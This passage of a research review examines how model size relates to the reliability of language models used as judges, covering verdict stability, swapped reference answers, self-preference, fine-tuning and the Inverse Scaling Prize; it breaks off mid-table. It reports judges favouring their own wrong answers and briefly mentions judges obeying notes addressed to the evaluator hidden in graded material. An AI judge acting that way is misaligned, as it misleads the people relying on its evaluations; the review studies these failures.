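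This effect can be large, as two judges of coherence show. Llama 3.1 8B kept 66.8% of its verdicts after rewording, and one version of DeepSeek-V4-Flash kept 62.8%. But Llama gave the same verdict on every repeat, while DeepSeek did so on only 63.0% of repeats, so their ΔJSS values were −0.332 and −0.002. The same thing happened when the researchers ran Claude Haiku 4.5 through an agent program that handled items in batches of fifty. On coherence, the share of verdicts unchanged by rewording fell from 79.2% to 56.0%, yet ΔJSS moved closer to zero, from −0.206 to −0.124.

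Eleven of the benchmark's 98 results fall below the 0.90 limit, and three of them are from the two smaller Qwen3 models. The 32B model kept its verdict after rewording more often than the 8B or 14B model, but without the limit, the coherence results would look like a steady decline with size (−0.168 for 8B, −0.204 for 14B and −0.272 for 32B).

On relevance, where all three results count, ΔJSS is closest to zero at 14B and slightly worse at 32B than at 8B. It therefore does not improve steadily with size, but this is weak evidence that the 32B model is worse than the 14B. Their 95% intervals overlap slightly (−0.020 to 0.012 for 14B and −0.062 to −0.014 for 32B), and the researchers did not test the sizes against each other. A rough calculation that treats the two results as independent gives a p-value of about 0.03, which would not remain significant after correction for the other comparisons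 in the table.

The gap also depends on which answers the calculation includes. Judges saw each pair of passages in both orders, but the published ΔJSS uses only one order. Subtracting the percentages in the table gives −0.038, −0.028 and −0.040, which removes most of the 14B model's advantage.

Bellibatlu and colleagues claim only that parameter count did not predict stability within one family in their tests. That caution is right, because they tested three sizes of one family and could not read some of the smaller models' results. They had planned to add OpenAI's 20- and 120-billion-parameter gpt-oss models, but dropped them because their free access was too slow.

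Their claim also applies only to ΔJSS. The share of verdicts that stay the same when the prompt is reworded rises with model size on all four tasks, as does the share that stay the same when the prompt is repeated. Someone who only wants the same verdict from a differently worded prompt would do better with the 32B model. Part of its advantage comes from following the required format. On the preference task, 11.2% of the 8B model's answers were unreadable, which count as disagreement in the benchmark, while the 32B model had none.

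### Size and discrimination across 20 judges

Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026) measured a different property in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*. They wanted to rank models from many judges' comparisons without treating every judge as equally good. In their method, the probability that judge k prefers model i to model j is

P = σ(γ_k (s_i − s_j)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

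Here s_i and s_j are the quality scores of the two models, and γ_k is the judge's discrimination. If one model's score is one point higher, a judge with γ = 2 prefers that model 88% of the time, and a judge with γ = 0.1 only 52%. The method estimates the quality scores and the judges' discrimination together, then gives more weight to judges with a higher γ.

The researchers describe the relation between size and discrimination as "noisy and not monotonic." Qwen2.5-7B had a γ of 1.80 on MT-Bench, well above the 1.13 of DeepSeek's 671-billion-parameter model. On UltraFeedback, a collection of answers with preference ratings, Qwen2.5-7B had the lower γ, at 1.30 compared with 1.56. Among the 18 of 20 judges whose sizes the paper lists, larger models still tend to have a higher γ, with a rank correlation of about 0.4 on MT-Bench and 0.6 on UltraFeedback.

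Most of these comparisons are between models from different families. The two gpt-oss models are a clean pair within one family, and their order depends on the benchmark. On MT-Bench, the 20B model had a γ of 1.82 and the 120B model 1.78, while on UltraFeedback the figures were 1.52 and 1.97. The MT-Bench difference is tiny, and the comparison of size and discrimination gives no confidence intervals, so it does not establish that the larger model discriminates less well there.

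The two Llama 4 models differ more. Both use 17 billion active parameters, but Maverick has 128 experts and Scout has 16. Maverick's γ was 1.44 on MT-Bench and 1.55 on UltraFeedback, compared with 0.09 and 0.80 for Scout. The model with more total parameters did better in this pair, although the paper lists the size of both as 17B.

A high γ does not guarantee accurate verdicts, because Xu and colleagues measure discrimination against the ranking the judges themselves produce. If most judges preferred longer answers, the ranking would reflect that preference, and a judge that ignored length could receive a low γ. Their method also assumes that judges' errors are independent after accounting for model quality and discrimination. The audit's results on mixed juries cast doubt on that assumption.

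### A demonstrated loss: answering questions about images

Saxena and colleagues found clear evidence that a larger model can do worse, though they studied how models answer questions, not how they judge answers. They gave 29,386 questions about images to 19 models from four families: Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5, Gemma 3 and Molmo 2. They split eight benchmarks into subtasks, such as organic chemistry or jigsaw puzzles, and compared every pair of sizes within each family on every subtask with at least 20 questions.

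In each comparison, the smaller model's net advantage is the number of questions only it got right minus the number only the larger model got right. On 150 jigsaw questions, for example, the 4-billion-parameter Molmo 2 model alone was right on 43 and the 8-billion-parameter model alone on 12, a net advantage of 31. A comparison counted as inverse scaling if the net advantage was 5 or more. Of the 10,434 comparisons, 375 (3.6%) met this threshold, with some in every family and every benchmark.

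Many of those cases could be due to chance, since a margin of five questions is small. The researchers therefore applied a one-sided McNemar test to each case, then corrected the results to limit the expected share of false positives among those called significant.

| Standard | Cases favouring the smaller model |
|---|---|
| Net advantage of at least 5 | 375 |
| p below 0.05, no correction | 133 |
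| Significant after correction for the 375 cases | 54 |
| Significant after correction for all 10,434 comparisons | 16 |

The last row is the fairest test. The researchers selected the 375 cases because the smaller model was ahead, so correcting for those cases alone is too lenient. By the last row's standard, some of the larger model's losses are real, but it was significantly better in 2,478 comparisons, about 150 times as many as it significantly lost.

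Even a large drop can fail this test. On 29 questions about the mechanics of materials, InternVL3.5 scored 62.1% at 38 billion parameters and 27.6% at 241 billion. The larger model missed ten questions that the smaller one got right, and the reverse never happened. A result like this would occur by chance about once in a thousand tries, which is not surprising among more than 10,000 comparisons, and it was not significant after the full correction. Scores on this subtask also rise and fall several times across the eight InternVL3.5 sizes.

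The researchers then asked the models to reason step by step. Of the 375 cases, the smaller model kept a net advantage of at least 5 in 96, and the larger model moved ahead in 101. The smaller model's median net advantage fell from 8 to zero. Some of that fall would have happened without the step-by-step reasoning, because results picked for being extreme tend to be less extreme when measured again. The smaller model also became less accurate in 251 cases, so the shrinking gap does not always mean that reasoning helped the larger one.

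Larger models also lose much less often when a family's largest model is compared with its smallest. The smallest led by five or more questions in only 9 of 666 such comparisons. When a larger model loses to a smaller one, the larger is often a mixture-of-experts model, but 193 cases remain when the analysis covers only dense models.

Two of the pairs in this study, Qwen3-VL-Instruct from 8B to 30B-A3B and InternVL3.5 from 14B to 30B-A3B, are also reversals on MM-JudgeBias. On the 132-question Forensic Detection test, the 14B InternVL3.5 model correctly answered 29 questions that the 30B-A3B model missed, and missed none that the 30B-A3B model answered correctly. That difference is far too lopsided to be chance, but the models were answering questions rather than judging answers, so it does not show that the larger model is a worse judge.

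The repeated runs in MM-JudgeBias measure how much a judge's scores vary on the same samples, but not how much they would vary on different ones. With about 200 samples per test, and assuming the widest possible spread of results, the scores of two equally robust judges could differ by up to roughly 0.04 because of which samples were chosen. LLaVA-Critic's fall (0.019) is well within that margin, and InternVL3.5's (0.034) is close to it. Only Qwen3-VL-Instruct's (0.060) is clearly larger, though it may partly reflect the lack of an option to abstain.

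## Why a larger model can judge worse than a smaller one

Larger models usually judge better, so when one actually judges worse than a smaller model, something must outweigh the benefits of its size. Researchers have proposed several causes. A larger model has more stored knowledge, which may override the evidence in the prompt. It may favour its own wrong answers more strongly. Its training may be less suited to judging, or it may have more parameters in total but use fewer for each token. A larger model can also look like a worse judge because it is more lenient or its scores move less, as discussed earlier.

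### Stored knowledge that overrides the reference

Judges often grade factual answers against a reference answer in the prompt, with an instruction to approve whatever matches it. If a judge learned the correct answer during training, a wrong or outdated reference will conflict with it.

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, created such conflicts deliberately. For about 3,450 questions from four sets, they swapped the correct reference for a wrong one and had GPT-4o write an answer to match each reference. Thirteen judges then graded both answers against both references. In a random swap, the wrong reference was the answer to a different question, with a person replacing a person or a number replacing a number. In a plausible swap, GPT-5 wrote a wrong but believable reference.

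For a question about Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*, the random swap replaced the correct reference, Shere Khan, with the actor Bing Russell. The last column below shows how often GPT-4o gave the right verdict for each kind of pairing, over 1,000 questions from NQ-Open.

| Reference in the prompt | Answer to grade | Right verdict | GPT-4o right (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shere Khan | Shere Khan | Correct | 94.5 |
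| Shere Khan | Bing Russell | Incorrect | 98.5 |
| Bing Russell | Shere Khan | Incorrect | 91.7 |
| Bing Russell | Bing Russell | Correct | 26.8 |

The accuracy gap, which the paper calls RPAG, is accuracy with the original references minus accuracy with the swapped ones. GPT-4o's accuracy averages 96.5% with the original references (the first two rows) and about 59.3% with the swapped ones (the last two), a gap of about 37 points. Nearly all of the loss comes from the last row, where GPT-4o rejected answers that matched the swapped reference.

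The next table gives the gap in percentage points after random swaps. Smaller is better.

| Judge | NQ-Open | SciQ (science) | PopQA | FreshQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 23.7 | 42.3 | 15.0 | 23.3 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 30.4 | 49.3 | 11.2 | 24.1 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 24.2 | 57.6 | 7.3 | 16.2 |
| Qwen3 4B | 23.7 | 44.3 | 11.9 | 23.2 |
| Qwen3 30B-A3B | 28.9 | 49.3 | 13.0 | 28.4 |
| Qwen3 4B, thinking | 14.6 | 40.0 | 3.4 | 10.5 |
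| Qwen3 30B-A3B, thinking | 7.2 | 13.8 | 1.9 | 3.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30.8 | 48.0 | 19.5 | 27.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 27.6 | 41.1 | 13.6 | 23.9 |
| GPT-4o | 37.3 | 48.7 | 27.1 | 32.8 |
| GPT-5 | 2.8 | 2.3 | 0.4 | 2.4 |

Lee, Hwang and colleagues suggest that extra capacity may make a model rely more on stored knowledge. Their best evidence comes from Qwen3 without thinking, where the 30B model had a larger gap than the 4B in all eight tests (four question sets, each with random and plausible swaps). Qwen2.5 32B had a larger gap than the 7B in five of eight. But Llama 3.1 70B had a smaller gap than the 8B in six of eight, and in the thinking versions of Qwen3, the larger model was far better after random swaps. Larger models clearly still have the problem, but it is not consistently worse in them.

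On NQ-Open, after random swaps, Qwen2.5 7B wrongly approved the true answer, which contradicted the reference, in only 1.4% of cases, compared with 25.4% for the 32B model and 35.4% for the 72B. This would be expected if larger models increasingly used stored knowledge to grade answers by whether they were true. However, the larger models also approved more of the answers that did match the reference (50.0% for the 7B, 58.1% for the 32B and 74.9% for the 72B), so part of the change is greater leniency. Leniency cannot explain all of it, because the larger models were also worse at distinguishing matching from non-matching answers, with a d′ of 0.9 and 1.0, compared with about 2.2 for the 7B.

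The researchers ran a control to check that conflict with stored knowledge was the cause. They had each judge answer the questions and, where its answer differed from the original reference, used that answer as the swapped reference. On NQ-Open the gap almost vanished. The judges could therefore grade against a replaced reference, so a general inability to follow the instructions did not cause their failures in the main test.

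The control also complicates the explanation. In these cases the original reference conflicts with the judge's own answer, so if the judge always relied on its stored knowledge, accuracy should have been lower with the original reference than with the swapped one. Accuracy was nearly identical with both. Disagreement alone is evidently not enough to make a judge ignore the reference, perhaps because its knowledge on these questions is weak.

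Qwen3 30B-A3B also had a much smaller gap on NQ-Open when the wrong reference was plausible (5.8 points) than when it was random (28.9 points). The gap seems to widen when the judge has strong grounds to reject the reference. It was larger when the swapped-in answer was a famous person, such as Dwayne Johnson as the star of *The Elephant Man*, than when it was someone obscure. It was small for facts that change quickly, about which a model's knowledge is less settled.

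One could object that a judge is right to reject such references, since an answer key that names Bing Russell as Mowgli's enemy is obviously wrong. Lee, Hwang and colleagues reply that the judge's task is to grade against the reference it is given, whatever it already knows. That describes the instruction fairly, but a large gap after random swaps does not predict equally large errors when references are merely out of date.

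GPT-5's small gap is harder to reconcile with the idea that more knowledge makes a worse judge. GPT-5 presumably knows at least as much as GPT-4o, yet its gap on NQ-Open was 2.8 points, compared with 37.3 for GPT-4o. The thinking version of Qwen3 30B-A3B likewise had a quarter of the gap of the non-thinking version. Telling GPT-4o to reason before its verdict had mixed results. Its gap on SciQ grew from 48.7 to 66.2 points after random swaps, while its gap on PopQA shrank from 27.1 to 15.7. The researchers read 50 cases in which a right verdict became wrong once GPT-4o reasoned, and in all 50 the reasoning relied on facts that contradicted the reference. An explicit instruction to use only the reference worked better, cutting the gap on NQ-Open to 22.5 points.

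Reliance on stored knowledge might also explain why judges in MM-JudgeBias approve answers about an image they cannot see. No one has tested this by comparing how often judges approve such answers when their stored knowledge covers the image's content and when it does not.

### Preference for the judge's own wrong answers

A judge that relies on its own solution may approve its own wrong answer. A stronger model could be more prone to this if its mistakes are more stable or more convincing. In Mahbub and Feng's study, larger models showed more self-preference, but a larger model has better reason to choose its own answers because more of them are right.

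*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) separated the two possibilities using tasks with checkable answers: 500 mathematics problems (MATH500), 1,000 factual questions (from MMLU) and programming tasks (MBPP+). Eleven judges from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families each compared their own answers with those of the same seven other models, with each pair of answers presented in both orders. The analysis uses only problems on which exactly one of the two answers was right.

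It produces two measures. The first is how often the judge was justified when it chose its own answer. The second is how often the judge chose its own answer when that answer was wrong and the other was right. Each cell below gives the first measure and then the second, in per cent.

| Qwen2.5 size | Mathematics | Factual questions | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 84.0 / 57.5 | 41.2 / 53.7 | 49.1 / 46.6 |
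| 7B | 93.5 / 56.9 | 69.4 / 63.6 | 77.2 / 47.7 |
| 14B | 95.2 / 59.5 | 77.2 / 68.4 | 78.3 / 53.6 |
| 32B | 97.7 / 71.0 | 79.8 / 76.0 | 89.6 / 50.2 |
| 72B | 97.3 / 86.2 | 84.1 / 73.5 | 85.1 / 62.7 |

Larger models tend to choose their own answers more often, both overall and when those answers are wrong. The 72B model chose its own answer far more often than the 3B model did, and that choice was much more often justified, but when its answer was wrong, it also rejected the correct alternative more often. From 8B to 70B, the rate at which Llama 3.1 chose its own wrong answers rose on all three tasks, by between 2 and 10 points. For Gemma 2, the rate rose only in mathematics, from 56.5% at 9B to 63.6% at 27B, and fell slightly on the other two tasks.

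A larger model that is more likely to choose its own answer when it is wrong is not necessarily a worse judge, because it may be wrong less often. Suppose a small model is wrong and its rival right on 30 problems in 100, and it picks its own answer on 55% of those, giving about 17 bad verdicts. If a large model is wrong and its rival right on only 8 problems in 100, it gives about 7 bad verdicts of this kind even if it picks its own answer on 85% of them.

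The 86.2% figure probably also rests on very few cases. It is an average that weights seven opponents equally, and a 72B model will rarely fail a mathematics problem that a 1B model solves. The rate was exactly 100% against five of the seven opponents, as might be expected with only a handful of problems. Against GPT-4o, the strongest opponent, the rates from 3B to 72B were 36.3%, 51.3%, 23.3%, 33.3% and 53.3%, with no steady rise. On factual questions, the 72B model chose its own wrong answer over GPT-4o's right one less often than the 3B model did (20.7% versus 58.7%).

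The problems that a strong model gets wrong tend to be hard or to have a tempting wrong answer, and a judge might prefer that answer whoever wrote it. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) therefore argues for a baseline, which is the judge's preference for an equally wrong answer from another model of similar ability. Only the amount by which the judge's preference for its own wrong answer exceeds this baseline counts as self-preference. The rates in the table have no such baseline, so they show that larger models often defend their own wrong answers, but not that they do so because the answers are their own.

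Studies that adjust for answer quality in other ways disagree about how model size relates to self-preference. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) subtracts a trusted score from the score a judge gives its own answer. Across models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, it found that larger ones tended to show less self-preference. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) found no significant correlation between the quality of a model's answers and its self-preference, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the stronger models, tended to mark its own answers down.

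The choice of measure probably accounts for some of the disagreement. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, found self-preference in every judge, but three measures gave different results. How often a judge ranks its own answer first doesn't account for how other judges rated that answer. A difference in raw scores is also misleading, because half a point from a generous judge means less than half a point from a strict one. The study therefore relies mainly on ranks.

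In Chen, Wei and colleagues' mathematics tests, judges preferred wrong answers less often when they reasoned before giving a verdict. The rate fell from 56.9% to 19.3% for Qwen2.5 7B, from 59.5% to 27.0% for the 14B model, and from 71.0% to 56.2% for the 32B model. The largest model improved least, and the rate still rose with size. It also rose with size across the 7B, 14B and 32B models that DeepSeek had fine-tuned to write long chains of reasoning (17.0%, 24.0% and 34.6%).

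### Training that matters more than size

Models in the same family may differ in training as well as size, and the training may affect judging more. Size cannot explain the differences between the two 70-billion-parameter Llama models in the self-preference study. On factual questions, Llama 3.3 chose its own wrong answer in 73.4% of cases and Llama 3.1 in 52.2%. The order reversed on programming, at 44.1% for Llama 3.3 and 67.6% for Llama 3.1.

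LLaVA-Critic shows how training can shrink the advantage of size. Xiong and colleagues trained two sizes of the critic on the same examples of judging, and measured how well the critics and the general models they were built from agreed with human labels.

| Size | Before critic training (%) | After critic training (%) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 55.0 | 68.9 | 13.9 |
| 72B | 70.1 | 71.5 | 1.4 |
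| Advantage of 72B | 15.1 | 2.6 | |

Before training, the small model was barely better than chance and the large one was well ahead, but afterwards they were almost level. When two sizes are this close, a small difference in how they respond to a bias test is enough to reverse their order. The gap may have narrowed for a simple reason, such as a limit on how well any model can match these labels. The figures also measure accuracy, whereas the reversal in LLaVA-Critic was in bias robustness.

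Fine-tuning can also change which of two model sizes judges better. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared six fine-tuned judges with the general models they were built on. Each judge compared every pair among six answers to each of 650 questions, in both orders. The paper's measure of instability is in effect the flip rate, so lower is better. The table gives results for the harder set, in which one model wrote all six answers to a question, so the answers were close in quality.

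| Model | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, general version | 0.687 | 0.815 |
| M-Prometheus, fine-tuned from it | 0.490 | 0.528 |
| JudgeLRM, fine-tuned from it | 0.757 | 0.643 |

The general 3B model was more stable than the general 7B, and the gap between them is too large to be due to the choice of questions. Both were still very poor, since a judge that picked answers at random would score about 0.5. M-Prometheus training made both sizes more stable and left little difference between them. JudgeLRM training improved the 7B but made the 3B worse, so the larger model was more stable. Either size can therefore be the more stable judge, depending on how the models are trained.

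Feng and colleagues suspect that JudgeLRM's training data contained human biases, and that the 7B model reasoned well enough to cope with them while the 3B model overfitted. They did not test this by cleaning the data. Five of the six fine-tuned judges were more stable than their starting models, but the test measures only consistency, not accuracy.

In *Making Bias Non-Predictive*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) make the most direct attempt to compare the effects of training and model size. They trained small Qwen3 models to ignore claims about majority opinion. Each training question had two options and a sentence such as "90% of people choose B". The claim pointed to the right option only half the time, so following it was no better than guessing.

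Training used reinforcement learning, in which a model produces several responses and becomes more likely to produce those that earn a high reward. The reward had three parts:

R = format + correctness + independence

A response earned the first part of the reward for setting out its reasoning in a readable form and the second for a right answer. The third part depended on whether the majority was right about the claim. When the majority was wrong, the model gained a bonus for the right answer and lost the same amount for following the majority. When the majority was right, the model gained no bonus for the right answer and was penalized for a wrong one. The model therefore earned nothing extra by agreeing with the majority or by opposing it for its own sake.

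The test used 432 questions from subjects absent from the training. The table shows accuracy when the claimed majority favoured the wrong answer.

| Qwen3 size | Untrained (%) | Trained (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 68.3 | 78.4 |
| 4B | 70.1 | 83.3 |
| 8B | 72.5 | 77.4 |
| 14B | 75.2 | not tested |

Without this training, accuracy rises by about seven points from the smallest model to the largest. Training the 4B model adds 13 points, which puts it well above the untrained 8B and 14B. Even the trained 1.7B model is more accurate than the untrained 14B. The trained 8B model is less accurate than the trained 4B, a reversal that was absent before training. The researchers do not explain this reversal, and it may have occurred only because settings chosen for the smaller models suited the 8B less well.

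The training data needed a balance of right and wrong majorities. When the researchers trained the 4B model only on wrong majorities, it kept 84.2% of its verdicts when the majority was wrong, up from 63.6%. But it kept only 71.2% when the majority was right, down from 90.4%, because it had learned to oppose the majority. The training in *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* seems to have caused the same kind of overcorrection.

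The gains carried over to some other cues but not to position. The 4B model's accuracy with irrelevant information added in favour of the wrong option rose from 45.9% to 85.0%, but its accuracy when the right answer came second fell from 47.7% to 40.9%. The study's main weakness as evidence about judges is that the models chose between short options in multiple-choice questions and did not grade other models' full answers. It also compares trained models with larger untrained ones, so it shows that training can matter more than size, but not that differences in training caused any particular reversal among released models.

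### Total or active parameters

Some larger models may judge worse than smaller ones because they have fewer active parameters and so do less computation on each token. In two of the three MM-JudgeBias reversals, the larger model is a mixture-of-experts model of this kind.

Feng and colleagues' main test includes three Qwen3 models of the same version, without thinking. Again, lower means more stable.

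| Model | Total parameters (billions) | Active parameters (billions) | Easier set | Harder set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 4 | 4 | 0.126 | 0.388 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 30.5 | 3.3 | 0.162 | 0.413 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 235 | 22 | 0.098 | 0.331 |

The order follows active parameters rather than total parameters. The step from 4B to 30B-A3B looks like a reversal by total size, but 30B-A3B has only about 3B active parameters, which makes it the smaller model by active size. The same pair produced the most consistent reversal in the swapped-reference study, and that reversal also disappears if active parameters are the right measure.

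The two smaller models differ by only 0.025 on the harder set, which could be due to the choice of questions. The difference also varies with the set-up. In a separate experiment by the same researchers on judges that debate one another, the baseline scores on the harder set were 0.386 for the 4B model and 0.649 for the 30B-A3B. The 30B-A3B scored higher in both experiments, but the gap was about ten times as large in the second.

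Active parameters do not fully explain the results, because in other pairs the model with more total parameters did better. In the swapped-reference study, the thinking version of 30B-A3B had about half the gap of the thinking 4B on NQ-Open and about a third on SciQ, despite having fewer active parameters. Llama 4 Maverick discriminated better than Llama 4 Scout, which has the same number of active parameters but fewer in total. Stored knowledge may depend more on total parameters and reasoning more on active ones, so that the better measure of size varies with the task, but this is a guess.

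Neither count works well across families. Casu, Battiato and Cavallaro (2026), in *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges*, tested six judges on nine biases. Google's Gemma-4-26B-A4B has 25.2 billion parameters, of which 3.8 billion are active, while NVIDIA's Nemotron-3-Super has 120 billion, of which 12 billion are active. Gemma kept 87.7% of its verdicts after the perturbations and Nemotron 84.0%, although Nemotron is larger on both counts. (These averages include one test in which the judge should change its verdict and scores for doing so.)

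The study also compares the Gemma model with DiffusionGemma, a version that Google retrained to fill in whole blocks of text at once instead of writing one token at a time. The comparison is unusually clean because the two have the same parameter counts and share most of their training. Casu and colleagues found no significant difference between them in accuracy or robustness, although DiffusionGemma repeated its verdicts slightly more often. A large change in how a model produces text therefore need not affect its quality as a judge. No one appears to have run the equivalent test for size, by training a dense model and a mixture-of-experts model on the same data and comparing them as judges.

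### The Inverse Scaling Prize and its four causes

Well before they studied judges, researchers looked for tasks on which larger models do worse. The Inverse Scaling Prize was a public contest to find such tasks, and entries were tested on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind. In *Inverse Scaling*, McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023) describe the contest's 99 entries and 11 winners, none of which qualified for the top two prize levels. They propose four reasons why larger models do worse on these tasks.

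A model with **strong priors** repeats what it learned in training even when the prompt requires something else. In one task, the model must complete the quotation "Absence makes the heart grow" with "heavy", and larger models were more likely to finish it with "fonder". In another, the prompt redefines π as 462 and the model must give its first digit. Grading against a swapped reference is very similar, since the prompt also contradicts what the model has learned.

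**Unwanted imitation.** Models learn to reproduce human mistakes in their training text, and larger models may reproduce them more faithfully. The winning example was a simple logical error that people often make. A judge could similarly learn human raters' preference for long or confident answers. Larger judges would then show the raters' biases more strongly, and a benchmark labeled by similar raters would not reveal it.

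A **distractor task** is an easier task that resembles the real one. A larger model performs the easier task instead, while a smaller model can do neither and guesses. Given "A beagle is not a type of ___", with "dog" and "pigeon" as options, larger models overlooked the "not" and chose "dog". When a model judges answers, the easier task may be to decide whether an answer is true, while the real task is to decide whether it matches the reference or the image. A distractor task and strong priors could equally explain why the larger Qwen2.5 models approved true answers that contradicted the reference.

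Worked examples in a prompt can mislead a larger model more than a smaller one if their answers are correct but share an accidental pattern, because larger models are better at finding the pattern. In one task, every sensible bet in the examples happened to win, and larger models then judged bets by their outcome. A grading prompt in which the longer answer wins in every example could mislead a judge in the same way, but none of the judging studies here tested this across model sizes.

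Later results on these tasks are a reason not to expect reversals to last. On 7 of the 11, performance began to improve again with Google's largest PaLM model (540 billion parameters), though on some of those it still did worse than the smallest PaLM. GPT-4 did well on the logic task but still failed on the altered quotations. McKenzie and colleagues expected distractor tasks and misleading examples to stop being a problem once models could do the real task, but found the other two causes harder to predict. GPT-5 was almost unaffected by swapped references, which suggests that strong priors can also lose their effect.

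They thought that one weakness, obeying instructions hidden in the material, would probably keep getting worse as models grew. Subramanian's test with notes to the evaluator suggests the opposite, since Claude Opus 5.5 resisted the notes far better than a 4-billion-parameter model did. The contest mostly used models that weren't trained to follow instructions, and it measured size by training computation, so its results are more useful for forming hypotheses about today's judges than as evidence about them.

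### Which causes have experimental support

Two experiments have tested how stored knowledge and training affect judging. When Lee, Hwang and colleagues changed only the reference and the answers that went with it, the same judges began to make errors. Wang, Zhao and colleagues changed a model's training but not its size, and this increased its resistance to misleading claims more than switching to a much larger model would have. Neither experiment proves that the factor it tested generally makes larger models judge worse than smaller ones, because the effect of a swapped reference grew with size in some families and shrank in others.

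The evidence on self-preference is observational. Larger Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models chose their own wrong answers more often, but without the baseline proposed in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, we can't be certain how much of this is a preference for their own work. The evidence that active parameters matter is a pattern in a few released models, with clear exceptions. Unwanted imitation, distractor tasks and misleading examples are still conjecture as explanations for why a larger model can judge worse.

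A decisive experiment would start with a well-established reversal, remove one suspected cause and see whether the reversal disappears. The closest evidence so far comes from the Qwen3 pair in the swapped-reference study. Without thinking, the 30B-A3B model had a larger gap than the 4B on every set of questions, but in the thinking versions it had a much smaller one after random swaps. However, Alibaba trained the thinking versions separately, so either the reasoning itself or the different training could explain the change.

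## Whether skill at solving problems predicts skill at judging answers

Lee and colleagues concluded from MM-JudgeBias that reliable judging is distinct from general reasoning. "Distinct" can mean at least three things here, and each needs different evidence.

The weakest claim is that solving and judging correlate imperfectly, so models ranked by how well they solve problems would fall in a somewhat different order if ranked by how well they judge answers. Showing this requires both scores for many models. It also requires an estimate of how noisy the scores are, because even two tests of the same skill would not correlate perfectly.

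A stronger claim is that a model can have one skill without the other. Evidence for this would be a model that can solve a kind of problem but can't judge answers to it, or the reverse, with a gap between the two skills too large to be due to chance.

The strongest claim is that a model uses separate internal mechanisms to solve problems and to judge answers. A difference in performance between the two tasks is not enough to show this. A teacher who knows the answer to an exam question may still mark a student's answer wrongly after misreading the handwriting, but that doesn't mean the teacher has a separate faculty for marking. To show that the mechanisms are separate, researchers would have to change one skill, for instance by training, and find the other unaffected.

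Suppose a small model solves 60% of problems and judges 70% of answers correctly, while a larger model in the same family solves 80% and judges 65% correctly. This reversal weakens the correlation between solving and judging, and shows that better solving need not bring better judging. It is not direct evidence that the two skills rely on separate mechanisms, because the larger model may work out the right answers while judging and still approve wrong ones too readily.

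### Across models, solving and judging rise together

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *S2J* (short for "Solve-to-Judge"), tested 12 models on solving problems and judging answers. They used up to 512 problems each from MMLU-Pro (questions on many subjects), MATH (mathematics) and GPQA (graduate-level science). Each model solved the problems and, separately, chose the better of two answers to each. They then repeated the judging with the correct answer in the prompt. The table gives averages over the three sets for the four general-purpose models. The R1-Distill models are Qwen models that DeepSeek fine-tuned to write long chains of reasoning.

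| Model | Problems solved (%) | Right verdicts (%) | Right verdicts, true answer supplied (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50.3 | 60.0 | 82.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 64.5 | 66.7 | 94.5 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 69.6 | 64.2 | 82.9 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 81.5 | 79.4 | 94.4 |

The other eight are critic models, also with 7 or 32 billion parameters. Across all 12 models, the published average scores for solving and judging have a correlation of about 0.90. Many of the models are closely related, so this correlation is based on fewer than 12 independent observations.

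The 12 models form six pairs of a smaller and a larger version. Each pair was compared on three problem sets. The larger version judged better in all 18 comparisons and solved more problems in 17 of them.

The correlation is still imperfect. Training in reasoning made R1-Distill-Qwen-7B better at solving problems than the larger Qwen2.5-32B, but the smaller model was slightly worse at judging answers. On GPQA, it solved 59.6% of the problems and gave the right verdict 46.1% of the time, while Qwen2.5-32B solved 46.1% and gave the right verdict 56.3% of the time.

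Supplying the true answer raised every model's accuracy, which the researchers take as a sign that solving ability is the bottleneck in judging. They say the models reach a similar level once they have the answer, but this describes the 32B models much better than the 7B ones. On GPQA, Qwen2.5-7B reached 75.2% and Qwen2.5-32B reached 92.8%. Averaged over the three sets, supplying the answer widened the gap between these two models from 6.7 points to 11.9, although it narrowed the gap between the 7B and 32B R1-Distill models from 15.2 to 11.5. If larger models judged better only because they know more answers, the gap should have shrunk in both pairs. Qwen2.5-7B evidently also has trouble using an answer it has been given.

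### One judge on subjects it can and cannot solve

Models differ in many ways besides solving ability. *Competence, Not Accuracy* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) avoids that problem by comparing one judge across several subjects. It treats a judge without an answer key as a hidden solver, which works out its own answer and approves any answer that matches.

Suppose a question has k possible answers and the judge finds the right one with probability c. It then approves right answers with probability c. If its mistakes are spread evenly over the wrong options, it approves a given wrong answer with probability (1 − c)/(k − 1). The researchers measure how well the judge separates the two with the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A judge with no discrimination has an AUC of 0.5. For the hidden solver,

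AUC = ½ [1 + c − (1 − c)/(k − 1)]

With four options and c = 0.70, the judge approves 70% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones, for an AUC of 0.80. With c = 0.25, the accuracy of random guessing, it approves 25% of both right and wrong answers, and the AUC is 0.5. In this model, a judge must solve problems more accurately than guessing would to tell right answers from wrong ones better than chance.

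A model that solves problems well won't necessarily judge answers well, because it may make the same mistakes as the model it is grading. If the judge with c = 0.70 reached the same wrong answer as the one it was grading every time it erred, it would approve 30% of wrong answers and its AUC would fall to 0.70.

The formula assumes a link between solving and judging, which needs to be tested on real judges. The researchers accept that checking can be easier than solving, for example when an answer has the wrong units. The table shows four judges from three developers. Each cell gives the share of problems solved, followed by the AUC.

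| Subject | DeepSeek-8B | Qwen-7B | MiMo-7B | DeepSeek-V4-flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
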